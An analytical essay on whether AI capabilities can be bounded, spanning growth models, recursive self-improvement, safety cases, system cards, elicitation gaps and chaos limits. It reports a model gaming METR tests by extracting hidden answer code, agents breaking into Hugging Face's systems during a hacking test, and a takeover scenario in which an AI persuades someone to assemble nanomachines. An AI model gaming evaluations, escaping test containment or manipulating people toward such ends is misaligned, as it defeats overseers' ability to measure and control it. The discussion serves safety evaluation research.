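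Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, fit a model of this kind to American economic history. In an earlier draft, they found that automation would speed up growth over the next 75 years, but so slowly that output would be only 4% higher by 2040, and 19% higher by 2060, than without the acceleration. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that the model assumes a fixed set of tasks. In Jones's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, while Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%.

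The objection about fixed tasks is the most relevant to invention. The 2% figure assumes that people with unlimited software would keep doing the same tasks as before. If they used it to design new machines that replaced other tasks, the old spending shares would be a poor guide to the gain.

### Methods, applications and adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue from the history of technology that AI's transformative effects on the economy and society will take decades, because AI methods, applications and adoption each move at their own speed. In an example from Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, a new version of a language model is a new method, a legal research tool that uses the model is an application, and adoption happens when law firms start to rely on the tool.

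Each stage has its own causes of delay. A developer can train a better model in months, but making a product reliable can take longer. Self-driving car companies tested prototypes on public roads for years before they could carry passengers without a safety driver, partly because they had to collect evidence of safety from real driving. Adoption can take longer still. When electric motors became available, many factory owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had rearranged their factories around many small motors and retrained their workers.

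Early data on AI fit this pattern. Narayanan's slides on the paper report that in 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

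Slow adoption limits AI's effect on society much more than it limits what AI can do. An AI that designs a working battery has that ability even if every manufacturer ignores the design for twenty years. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that AI will not greatly outperform trained people at forecasting or persuasion, but that claim is about limits on capability and would need separate evidence. Adoption does limit capability when the AI needs other people's cooperation, for example if it can't test its battery until a factory agrees to build one.

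### A biology laboratory and a software release

Two studies measured how much AI's help with part of a task improves results on the whole task. In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 novices doing biology tasks in a physical laboratory. They assigned about half to use AI models and the internet, and the rest to use the internet alone. Together, the tasks resembled the process of making a virus from genetic material. Of the novices with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

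The difference is about four people versus five, so the trial could not distinguish a modest benefit from none. Novices with AI did better at four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of novices with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it. Combining the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

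The trial is evidence that good written advice does not quickly replace practical skill. It does not set an upper bound, even for novices, because it used AI models from mid-2025, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026. It also tested people who took advice from AI, so it provides little evidence about an AI that directs skilled technicians or laboratory robots.

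Software development doesn't have to wait for cells to grow, but other steps can still delay it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Amdahl's formula would give this result if writing code took about 36% of the time needed for a release and AI made it 2.8 times faster. This calculation is only an illustration, because more coding activity is not the same as faster coding, and some of the extra code may be of little use. Still, a forecast that assumed releases would grow as much as coding activity would have been far too high.

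### Whether AI research can speed itself up

AI research may be the field where these delays matter least, because a developer can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model works. If AI improved AI quickly enough, it might also find ways around the other bottlenecks sooner. Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether AI has reached self-sustaining acceleration, which they define as progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and computer chips.

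In their model, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which adds to the research effort, which finds better algorithms. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The process accelerates by itself when the product of three elasticities exceeds 1:

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to better algorithms) > 1.

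They put the first term at about 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the amount of research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They put the third at about 6.5, measuring capability with an index that Epoch builds from many benchmarks. The second term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model one point higher on the index has to make research about 15% more productive.

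The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported that a newer model made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, because (ln 4)/16 ≈ 0.09. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high. A twofold gain would be about 4% a point.

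The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms become 1.5 to 10 times more efficient each year, with the lowest figure for small models. A figure below 3 would raise the threshold. If the true figure is 10 and research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, below the estimate of 9%. That estimate is also an average over a period in which AI's usefulness was growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

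Even if acceleration begins, it may not last. Cunningham and colleagues show that if training a model requires two processes and AI speeds up only one, the other soon accounts for nearly all the cost, as in Amdahl's formula. They also show that a growth spurt ends unless AI starts to improve that other process too. Some parts also have little room for improvement. Code that already runs at half of the highest possible efficiency, for example, can at most double in efficiency. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise finds that research can become hard enough to end a period of self-amplification. In its model, AI can also enter such a period before anyone sees progress speed up, so steady progress today is weak evidence that none has begun.

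Other frictions affect the supply of computing power. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year by multiplying three annual trends: hardware improves by a factor of 1.5, investment grows by a factor of 2.5, and algorithms improve by a factor of 3. If investment stopped growing, the product would fall from about 11 to 4.5. More advanced models might also need much more computing power, and developers could run out of good training data, although models may be able to learn from data they generate themselves. Genewein and colleagues say that such frictions usually turn runaway growth into an S-shaped curve, but that nobody knows at what point growth would slow in AI research.

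### Ways round a bottleneck

Critics of the third position reply that slow experiments limit an AI less than the formula *T* ≥ *nτ* suggests, because an AI can reduce both *n* and *τ*. To reduce *n*, it can choose experiments that reveal more, or run possible follow-ups before it knows which one it will need. For example, if a project depends on ten yes-or-no results in sequence, a laboratory could prepare for all 1,024 combinations and test them at once. This quickly becomes expensive, since thirty results would have about a billion combinations.

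Researchers can reduce *τ* by replacing a slow experiment with a faster one, such as using cells in a dish instead of live animals, or a computer simulation instead of either. Amodei hopes that better models of human biology will reduce the number of rounds clinical trials need. But researchers have to check a simulation against reality before relying on it, and for a drug against ageing that check could take decades.

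People can invent ways to ease a bottleneck. The cost of reading a genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude because people worked on that problem directly. Genewein and colleagues similarly argue that the more that work only people can do delays everything else, the more anyone would pay to automate it. One commenter on the forum LessWrong doubts that anyone can be confident that most of the bottlenecks in Amodei's essay are unavoidable, given how much intellectual labour AI could apply to each. Another expects human-like robots to speed up physical experiments at least tenfold.

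These replies are good arguments against treating today's bottlenecks as permanent. In the earlier example, an invention that makes the last 10% of the project ten times faster raises the maximum speed-up from 10 to 100. But the invention has to come first, and it may require slow experiments of its own. Amodei accepts that intelligence will increasingly find ways round the other factors, and says the main question is how fast and in what order this will happen. His critics mostly disagree with him about the speed.

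### Nanotechnology as a test case

The disagreement would matter a great deal if advanced nanotechnology were developed. In the 1980s, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that tiny machines could build objects by placing molecules in exact positions. If such machines could also copy themselves, an AI that controlled them would need few factories, suppliers or human workers.

Scientists have disputed whether physics allows machines to build products molecule by molecule. The chemist Richard Smalley objected that the machines' "fingers" would be too thick to control individual atoms and would stick to them. Drexler replied that his designs did not need such fingers, and that ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins, already assemble molecules to a plan. Smalley answered that biological machinery works in water and can't make materials such as steel or silicon. In 2006 a committee of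 the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing might become.

The other dispute is about time. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* quotes a scenario that Yudkowsky published in 2022, in which an AI orders proteins from commercial laboratories and persuades someone to mix them. The mixture forms a first small factory that builds more advanced machines. This would be fast only if the AI could work out a successful design with little or no trial and error. Defenders can point to AI programs that predict protein shapes well, a problem that decades of physical modelling had not solved. Sceptics can answer that knowing a protein's shape doesn't establish that thousands of new parts will work together, and that new kinds of machine rarely work the first time.

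One of the LessWrong commenters argues that nanotechnology, if possible, would remove the limit on the rate of experiments. That may be right once the technology exists, but it can't speed up the experiments needed to build the first working machines. People disagree about how many of those experiments an AI would need, and nobody has good evidence about it.

Nintil suggests that these scenarios probably run into physical limits, but argues that AI could be dangerous without such scenarios. Even if advanced nanotechnology is impossible, a system with fast reactions, a perfect memory and superior planning could do great harm in a society that runs on computer networks, though it would be severely limited in seventeenth-century London. Showing that nanotechnology will take fifty years would therefore put a bound on only one of AI's routes to power.

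### Bounds that come with a date

Some limits of this kind are firm. If doctors first give a drug to 60-year-olds in 2027, nobody will have observed by 2037 whether it keeps people alive to 130, because none of those patients will be older than 70. This holds for any AI, however intelligent. But it limits only what people can observe by 2037, and the drug might still work. Amodei similarly says that AI might double the human lifespan within a decade without anyone being able to tell yet.

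Most other delays would set upper bounds only if someone proved a minimum for the number of experiments a project needs and for the time each one takes. Nobody has proved either for a cure for ageing. Estimates such as Amodei's 5 to 10 years are forecasts, and an unexpected shortcut could make them wrong.

These limits also mostly delay results rather than prevent them. An AI that has to wait ten years for a set of experiments can still get the results. Among Amodei's factors, physical laws are permanent limits, and chaos can make some forecasts permanently impossible. Missing data can also be a permanent limit if every trace of an event has disappeared. Human laws, habits and slow factories can change, and an inventive AI might help change them.

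Delays can still be valuable. If a dangerous technology needs at least five years of visible construction, governments have at least that long to respond. But delays don't affect every use of AI equally. A company with a new medicine has to satisfy regulators, doctors and patients, whereas a criminal with a new way into a bank's computers needs nobody's approval. Jones points out that weak links may slow AI's benefits while speeding up its risks, since an attacker has to break only one link. Laboratory work would also delay some attackers, as it did the novices in the biology trial, but not those who attack entirely by computer.

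## Bounding one AI system at a time by testing it

People who hold the fourth position want each developer to show, before releasing an AI system, that it cannot do certain dangerous things. This doesn't require knowing what all possible AI systems could do, just as an engineer can certify that a bridge will carry its traffic without knowing how strong a bridge could ever be. Nobody has to predict the inventions of 2040, because the systems of 2040 will get their own tests. Testers also have an actual system to experiment on, unlike people who reason about superintelligence.

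*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could make a safety case for the risk of cyberattacks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. The nuclear, railway and aviation industries already write them. The template uses an inability argument, which claims that a system could not cause a certain harm even if it had no safeguards. According to the paper, developers in 2024 mostly relied on inability arguments, whether or not they spelled them out.

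### The inability argument step by step

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe a similar argument for catastrophes in general. Together, the two versions give six steps:

1. Name the harm, including who would cause it, how, and to what target. In one example from Goemans and colleagues, a technical person with no security expertise uses the AI to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure.
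2. Find a test task that is easier than the harm and required for it. For cyberattacks, this could be a set of "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text.
3. Elicit the model's best performance with good prompts, tools, scaffolding and fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task.
4. Show that the model still fails. In the cyber example, the person with AI help must still do worse than an apprentice in cybersecurity.
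5. Add a margin, because users may find better tools and methods after the test.
6. Set an expiry date. Clymer and colleagues limit each safety case to a "deployment window", after which regulators have to reassess the system, much as they renew certificates in other industries.

The main inference, in steps 2 to 4, is that if causing the harm requires being able to do the test task, and the system cannot do the task, then it cannot cause the harm. This is valid, but it is hard to establish that causing the harm requires that ability. For example, a burglar who fails a lock-picking test may still be able to get in by breaking a window.

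Failing an easy test task is more informative than failing a hard one, since a system that can't do an easy part of a harmful task is probably far from doing the whole task. But models pass easy tests sooner. A model that passes may still be unable to cause the harm, but showing that would take a different argument.

The conclusion of a safety case is also probabilistic. Clymer and colleagues require the chance of a catastrophe during the deployment window to be below some limit, such as 0.1%. If a safety case depends on five independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only about 77%. If one of them is false, a catastrophe might still be very unlikely, but the safety case would no longer show that.

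Suppose a model becomes dangerous once it can complete software tasks that take a skilled person 100 hours, and testers find that it can complete 10-hour tasks. They add a margin of a factor of 3 for elicitation methods they may have missed, which raises the estimate to 30 hours. If better tools then double the length of task it can complete every six months, the model will reach 100 hours after about ten months, so the assessment should expire before then. But if the original measurement could also be too low by a factor of 4, the estimate could rise to 120 hours, and the model may already be dangerous.

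### Claude Opus 5.5 and novel weapons

Anthropic used reasoning of this kind in September 2026. Its safety policy distinguishes CB-1 capabilities, which relate to making known chemical or biological weapons, from CB-2 capabilities, for novel ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's pre-release tests, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Anthropic therefore claims no upper bound that would exclude CB-1 capabilities, and relies on safeguards to address them.

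The case that Opus 5.5 is not at CB-2 rests mostly on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, an earlier model. The two performed similarly, and Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had led Anthropic to conclude that Mythos 5.1 was not at CB-2. Anthropic says these weaknesses limit how well the model can substitute for scarce human experts. In the inability argument's terms, the model cannot fully supply the expertise needed to make novel weapons.

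In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 had likewise compared that model with one the company had already assessed. Such comparisons save work, but if testers missed an ability in the first model, they may miss it in its successors too.

*Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz's review of the July system card, reports that Anthropic considered Opus 5 the weaker model in biology because it spent effort on unproductive checks of its own work, misjudged the scope of tasks, and over-engineered them. These sound more like bad working habits than missing knowledge, so a skilled user might correct some of them with better instructions. Mowshowitz also complains that the tests of autonomy have become so easy that they no longer tell models apart, which leaves Anthropic to judge by impressions.

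Anthropic also writes the threshold that its models have to stay below. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the threshold for novel weapons among the rules the company had changed since its previous report. The change may well have been an improvement, but readers now have to check which definition applied before comparing "not CB-2" across models.

By 11 November, Anthropic had published a system card for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2. The card includes a section on biological threats, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The finding about Opus 5.5, by then seven weeks old, did not apply to the new model.

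### How OpenAI stopped ruling out critical cyber capabilities

OpenAI calls a model's cybersecurity capability "Critical" if the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then in development, met the Critical threshold. OpenAI had not shown that it did, but considered the uncertainty reason enough to pause any internal work on the model that fell short of stricter security rules. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence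 that Astra might meet the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that it did.

The evidence consisted of tasks that Astra completed. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, all disclosed between June and August. While working on it, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also built an attack that took control of a computer's command line when a well-protected browser opened a file.

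These results are lower bounds, so better elicitation can't overturn them. OpenAI still had to use some judgement, because it described successful attacks on only a few systems and its definition refers to "many".

Once a model crosses a threshold, its developer can no longer argue that it is unable to cause the harm, and has to argue that safeguards will prevent it. Clymer and colleagues call this a control argument and expected developers to rely on it more as AI improved. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has other safeguards for the requests that Astra does not refuse. A refusal rate on known jailbreaks does not set an upper bound, because attackers can keep inventing new ones.

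### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR, which tests what AI models can do, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes at a stated success rate, here 50%. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

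GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same scaffolding. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
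| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None reported |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success overstates its ability if it couldn't have. Discarding these attempts avoids the choice, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

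The testers wanted to measure the model's skill at the assigned task, but the model could also act on the computer that held the answers. Its cheating shows skill at finding and exploiting flaws in a test, which is a different ability from writing software and possibly a more worrying one.

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The judgement seems sensible, but it depends on the model being close to the trend. The same reasoning could mislead testers about a model far above the trend, which is the kind they most need to catch.

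OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff also had to approve METR's post. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Cheating can make a model look better than it is, and poor elicitation can make it look worse. The elicitation gap is the difference between what testers get a model to do and what someone could get it to do. This gap can be large even when the testers know the model well, as Astra's results on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 show.

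ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and scores better by using fewer actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra, published on the same day, each using a different harness (the software that connects the model to the games). Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% with a second harness, for about $19,000.

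The standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The second harness uses features designed by OpenAI. It also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long histories to save space.

With the standard harness, Astra's score rose from 38.6% to 54.8%, 59.3% and 62.7% as testers raised its reasoning effort from medium to maximum in three steps. With the second harness, it scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort turned off. Testers with only the standard harness could easily have mistaken 62.7% for something close to Astra's best, because shrinking gains usually suggest that there is little left to find. Goemans and colleagues advise testers to keep improving prompts, training and scaffolding until the gains diminish. This is good advice, but here the gains from one setting diminished while a large gain from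 another was still available.

OpenAI had found a similar gap in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history became too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the score on the public set of games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only a sixth as much text.

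Differences between harnesses also distort comparisons between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The two scores were obtained with different harnesses, so much of the apparent progress came from the software around the model.

GPT-5.6 Sol's results are also a problem for the second step of the inability argument. OpenAI says the model had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, yet even its improved score on the games was below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester. A model that fails at a task people find basic might therefore still succeed at a more advanced one. The inference is safe only if the harm requires the basic task.

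### Other evidence on the elicitation gap

In the 2023 paper *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed ways to improve a model after its main training. They expressed each improvement as the increase in training computation that would have had the same effect. Most were equivalent to increasing it more than fivefold, and some more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

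*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) examined what an attacker could do with little computing power. Using the equivalent of eight hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip, the researchers improved an agent's performance on a set of hacking exercises by more than 40% relative to its baseline. A developer's pre-release test would miss gains like this unless the testers had tried the same methods.

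These gaps vary too much to correct scores by a standard factor. The second harness multiplied Astra's score by 1.6, the two settings multiplied GPT-5.6 Sol's by 2.9, and better scaffolding had earlier multiplied GPT-4 Turbo's score on one security test by 20. Researchers also tend to publish the striking cases, so the typical gap may be smaller.

OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the puzzle games because it was surprisingly low. A developer has less reason to investigate a low score on a test of weapons knowledge, because a low score there makes the model easier to release. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could also lead evaluators to choose tasks on which a system does badly. Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

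### How defenders of testing reply

Defenders of testing can accept these objections and ask for wider margins. Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds, so that a model can be somewhat more capable than its tests indicated without being dangerous. For example, if elicitation might triple a score and the danger starts at 90%, the model would have to score below 30%. Wider margins also produce more false alarms, because many harmless models will score above 30%.

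Developers can also act before the evidence is conclusive. OpenAI, for example, was planning as though each new model could reach "High", the level below Critical, in cybersecurity before any of its models had done so. This avoids relying on a doubtful upper bound but gives up some of the benefit of having one.

Defenders of testing can also point to an exception Barnett and Thiergart make for human misuse, where testers only have to get more out of the system than the attackers can. Testers can plausibly do that when the attackers are novices. METR, for instance, had a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual guardrails and could read its raw reasoning. It is less plausible that testers can outdo governments, which Goemans and colleagues say may have private collections of software flaws to train a model on.

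Fine-tuning a model before testing it can give stronger evidence that it can't do a task. If the model still fails after training on worked examples, Clymer and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that it can't do the task the way the examples show. It might still succeed in a way nobody thought to demonstrate.

For dangers that testers did not foresee, Goemans and colleagues propose that developers monitor how people use the system, revise the safety case when new risks appear, and take the system offline in an emergency. This can work when harm develops slowly enough for someone to notice and stop it, and the developer controls access to the system. A developer that has published the model's files no longer has that control, because others will have copies. Developers also lose money when they withdraw a product.

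These replies justify some bounds, especially for weak models and narrowly described harms. If experts spend months trying to get a model to solve beginners' hacking exercises and it still can't, it's reasonable to conclude that it won't break into a power station next week.

### One model, listed harms, known tools and a limited time

Such a bound covers one model, though evaluators can sometimes extend it to close relatives. METR had judged that further incremental development of models similar to GPT-5 was unlikely to create certain risks. It later estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend, and found no critical change in the model's design, its training incentives or what it had access to. METR therefore kept its low assessment of those risks. Tests of separate models also don't cover what the models could do together, so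 Clymer and colleagues ask developers to assess interactions between systems as a separate step.

The bound also covers only the harms on the testers' list. Goemans and colleagues divide cyberattacks into conventional ones, which testers can list, and novel ones, which they may be unable to foresee. They say that perhaps the main challenge for safety cases about advanced AI is uncertainty about whether such a list is complete.

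Tools are a harder problem when the system can make its own. In another set of runs on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. For one maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict where patrols would move. These are modest inventions, but they show that a list of a system's tools made at the start of testing may be incomplete an hour later. Clymer and colleagues require evidence that a system will remain unable to do the test tasks even as it learns or changes during the deployment window. This evidence would be difficult to get for a system that invents well.

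The bound normally covers the period from release onward, but a model can do harm before then. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks to improve how it isolates and monitors its own systems.

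## How far above human skill the ceilings lie

Greater intelligence helps an AI only on tasks where people fall short of what is possible. If the best humans already perform close to the ceiling on the tasks that matter most, a superintelligence could do little better, and we could set an upper bound on its performance without testing it. People who think nobody can bound an inventive AI usually assume there is a lot of room to improve on humans at almost every task, while those who expect AI to change society slowly often think there is little room at some important ones.

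Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, describe two kinds of task that leave little room to improve on human skill. Some, like tic-tac-toe, are so easy that people already do them almost perfectly, and others are so hard that nobody could do them well, however intelligent they were. They accept that people are far from the ceiling on many tasks, but argue that chaos theory proves a low ceiling on some others, mainly those that involve predicting the future. They consider an agent with unlimited thinking power that must still obey the laws of physics, so anything it can't do is also beyond every weaker AI.

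### Twelve bounces of a pinball

AI Impacts, which published the argument, uses a simplified game of pinball to show how quickly small errors grow in a chaotic system. Three disks, each with radius *R* = 2 centimetres, stand in a triangle with gaps of *L* = 5 centimetres between them. The board is flat and frictionless, and the player tries to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

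Imagine two balls that start side by side, moving in the same direction, with a tiny distance *d* between their paths:

1. They hit the first disk at slightly different points. Because the disk is curved, its surface faces a slightly different direction at each point, and the difference is an angle of at least *d*/*R*.
2. A ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrives, so the directions of the two balls now differ by twice as much, at least 2*d*/*R*.
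3. They travel at least a distance *L* to the next disk. By then they are at least 2*dL*/*R* apart, which is 5*d*.

The uncertainty therefore grows at least fivefold with each bounce. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of at least 5¹², or about 2.4 × 10⁸. A launch error the size of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, has become an error of at least 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the centre of the disk might miss it completely. The rules of motion are simple geometry, and thinking harder about them doesn't improve the prediction.

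Better measurement helps only a little, because each extra bounce requires five times the precision of the one before. A starting error of *d*₀ grows to size *s* after about ln(*s*/*d*₀)/ln 5 bounces. A player who can aim to within a tenth of a millimetre loses track of the ball after three or four bounces. Improving the aim a millionfold, to the width of an atom, adds fewer than nine more.

AI Impacts attributes the limit of 12 bounces partly to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, but that limit seems stricter than the principle requires. For a steel ball of about 80 grams, the principle allows a precision of roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres, ten million times smaller than an atom. At atomic scale, the more immediate problem is that the ball and the disks are made of vibrating atoms. Even with ten million times the precision, though, the player would gain only ten more bounces.

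Weather is a more useful example. Heninger and Johnson say that after about 10 days, simulations of the atmosphere predict the weather less accurately than a guess based on the local historical climate. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* puts the limit at about 15 days. Short-range forecasts have improved at a roughly steady rate for decades. Heninger and Johnson guess that this is because exponential growth in computing power has offset exponential growth in the difficulty of the problem.

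Some facts about chaotic systems remain predictable. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next November, but the average rainfall for the month is easy to estimate. A superintelligence might find patterns of this kind that we have missed, though in some systems even the averages change unpredictably.

Heninger and Johnson also apply the argument to people. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, though nobody knows whether the brain as a whole does. If it does, even a superintelligence could not reliably predict how a particular person would respond to everything it said, and would find it harder to control that person precisely over a long period.

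### Replies to the chaos argument

One reply to the argument that chaos makes intelligence nearly useless is that it would also have implied that humans, who live in the same chaotic world, could never reach the Moon. To show that AI can't do much better than people, one would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities worth exploiting.

Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, similarly accepts that prediction has limits but denies that humans must be close to them. In the pinball game, for example, a player who can foresee three bounces is well below the limit of 12. Sotala is responding to Neil Lawrence, whom he quotes as arguing that our limited ability to predict fundamentally limits our ability to make intelligent decisions.

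His evidence is that some people forecast much better than others. In the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting contest, the best participants, known as superforecasters, beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified data, although they had no special expertise on most of the questions. They also predicted events 300 days ahead better than the other participants predicted events 100 days ahead. (Hindustan Times, citing a 2015 study, gives 60 days instead of 100.) These results show that ordinary forecasters had room to improve, but not how much better a forecaster could be than the superforecasters.

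Some of Sotala's other evidence favours the chaos argument. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that such forecasting is impossible, because history can depend on accidents as small as the sex of the embryo that became Hitler. But both groups may have used poor methods, as the later success of superforecasters on shorter-term questions suggests. In 2016 Sotala concluded that the limits of prediction hardly set a meaningful upper bound on AI. In a revised manuscript, he claims only that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence, and his evidence supports this weaker claim better.

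A different reply is that controlling a system requires less foresight than predicting it. Suppose the pinball player could measure the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre after every bounce and give the ball a small push. The error would grow to about half a millimetre before the player could measure and correct it again. The player might keep the ball between the disks indefinitely without being able to predict its path five bounces ahead. In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke described a general method for using such small, well-timed pushes to hold a chaotic system on a regular path.

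The sensitivity that makes chaotic systems hard to predict also lets a small push have a large effect. But the controller has to keep measuring and pushing, because the uncertainty starts to grow again if it loses contact. Nobody has enough sensors to steer the weather this way, or a known means of doing it. A human opponent can also counteract the controller's pushes.

An agent can also choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable events. A builder can put a roof on a house without knowing when it will rain. Professional pinball players catch the ball on their flippers and then aim for a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to them, so the ball spends little time in the chaotic part of the board. AI Impacts describes this strategy as evidence that chaos limits what a player can do, while critics take it as evidence that skilled players can do very well despite chaos. Both are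 right, since the ceiling on predicting the ball's path is low but the ceiling on scoring points is apparently much higher.

The replies leave the limit on prediction in place but show that it limits what an agent can achieve only when the agent needs a long-range prediction, can't make corrections along the way, and has no other way to reach its goal. How often all three conditions hold in practice is an empirical question.

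### Chess and Go

Headroom above human skill is easiest to measure in games. Chess players have Elo ratings, and a player rated *D* points below an opponent should score an average of 1/(1 + 10^(*D*/400)) points a game, with a draw worth half a point. Magnus Carlsen reached 2882 in 2014, the highest rating any human has had. The best chess engines are rated around 3,600. At that gap of about 720 points, Carlsen at his peak would score about 1.6 points in 100 games, or roughly three draws and no wins. The comparison is rough because engine ratings come almost entirely from games against other engines.

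Chess engines appear to be getting close to perfect play. In 2020 researchers reported that when DeepMind's program AlphaZero played against itself, about 88% of games were drawn at one second a move, and about 98% at one minute a move. Organisers of engine tournaments often use unbalanced openings, because otherwise nearly every game would be a draw. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and if so, the best engines have little left to gain against a perfect opponent.

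Engines can still get better at beating people, who make mistakes that a perfect opponent wouldn't. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon beat the engine Komodo 5–1 in a match where Komodo started every game without a knight. Developers later trained versions of another engine, Leela Chess Zero, to play with missing pieces, and the version without a knight has beaten grandmasters in fast games. It does well by looking for positions where people are likely to make mistakes. With a larger advantage, such as an extra queen, and plenty of time to think, a grandmaster should still win.

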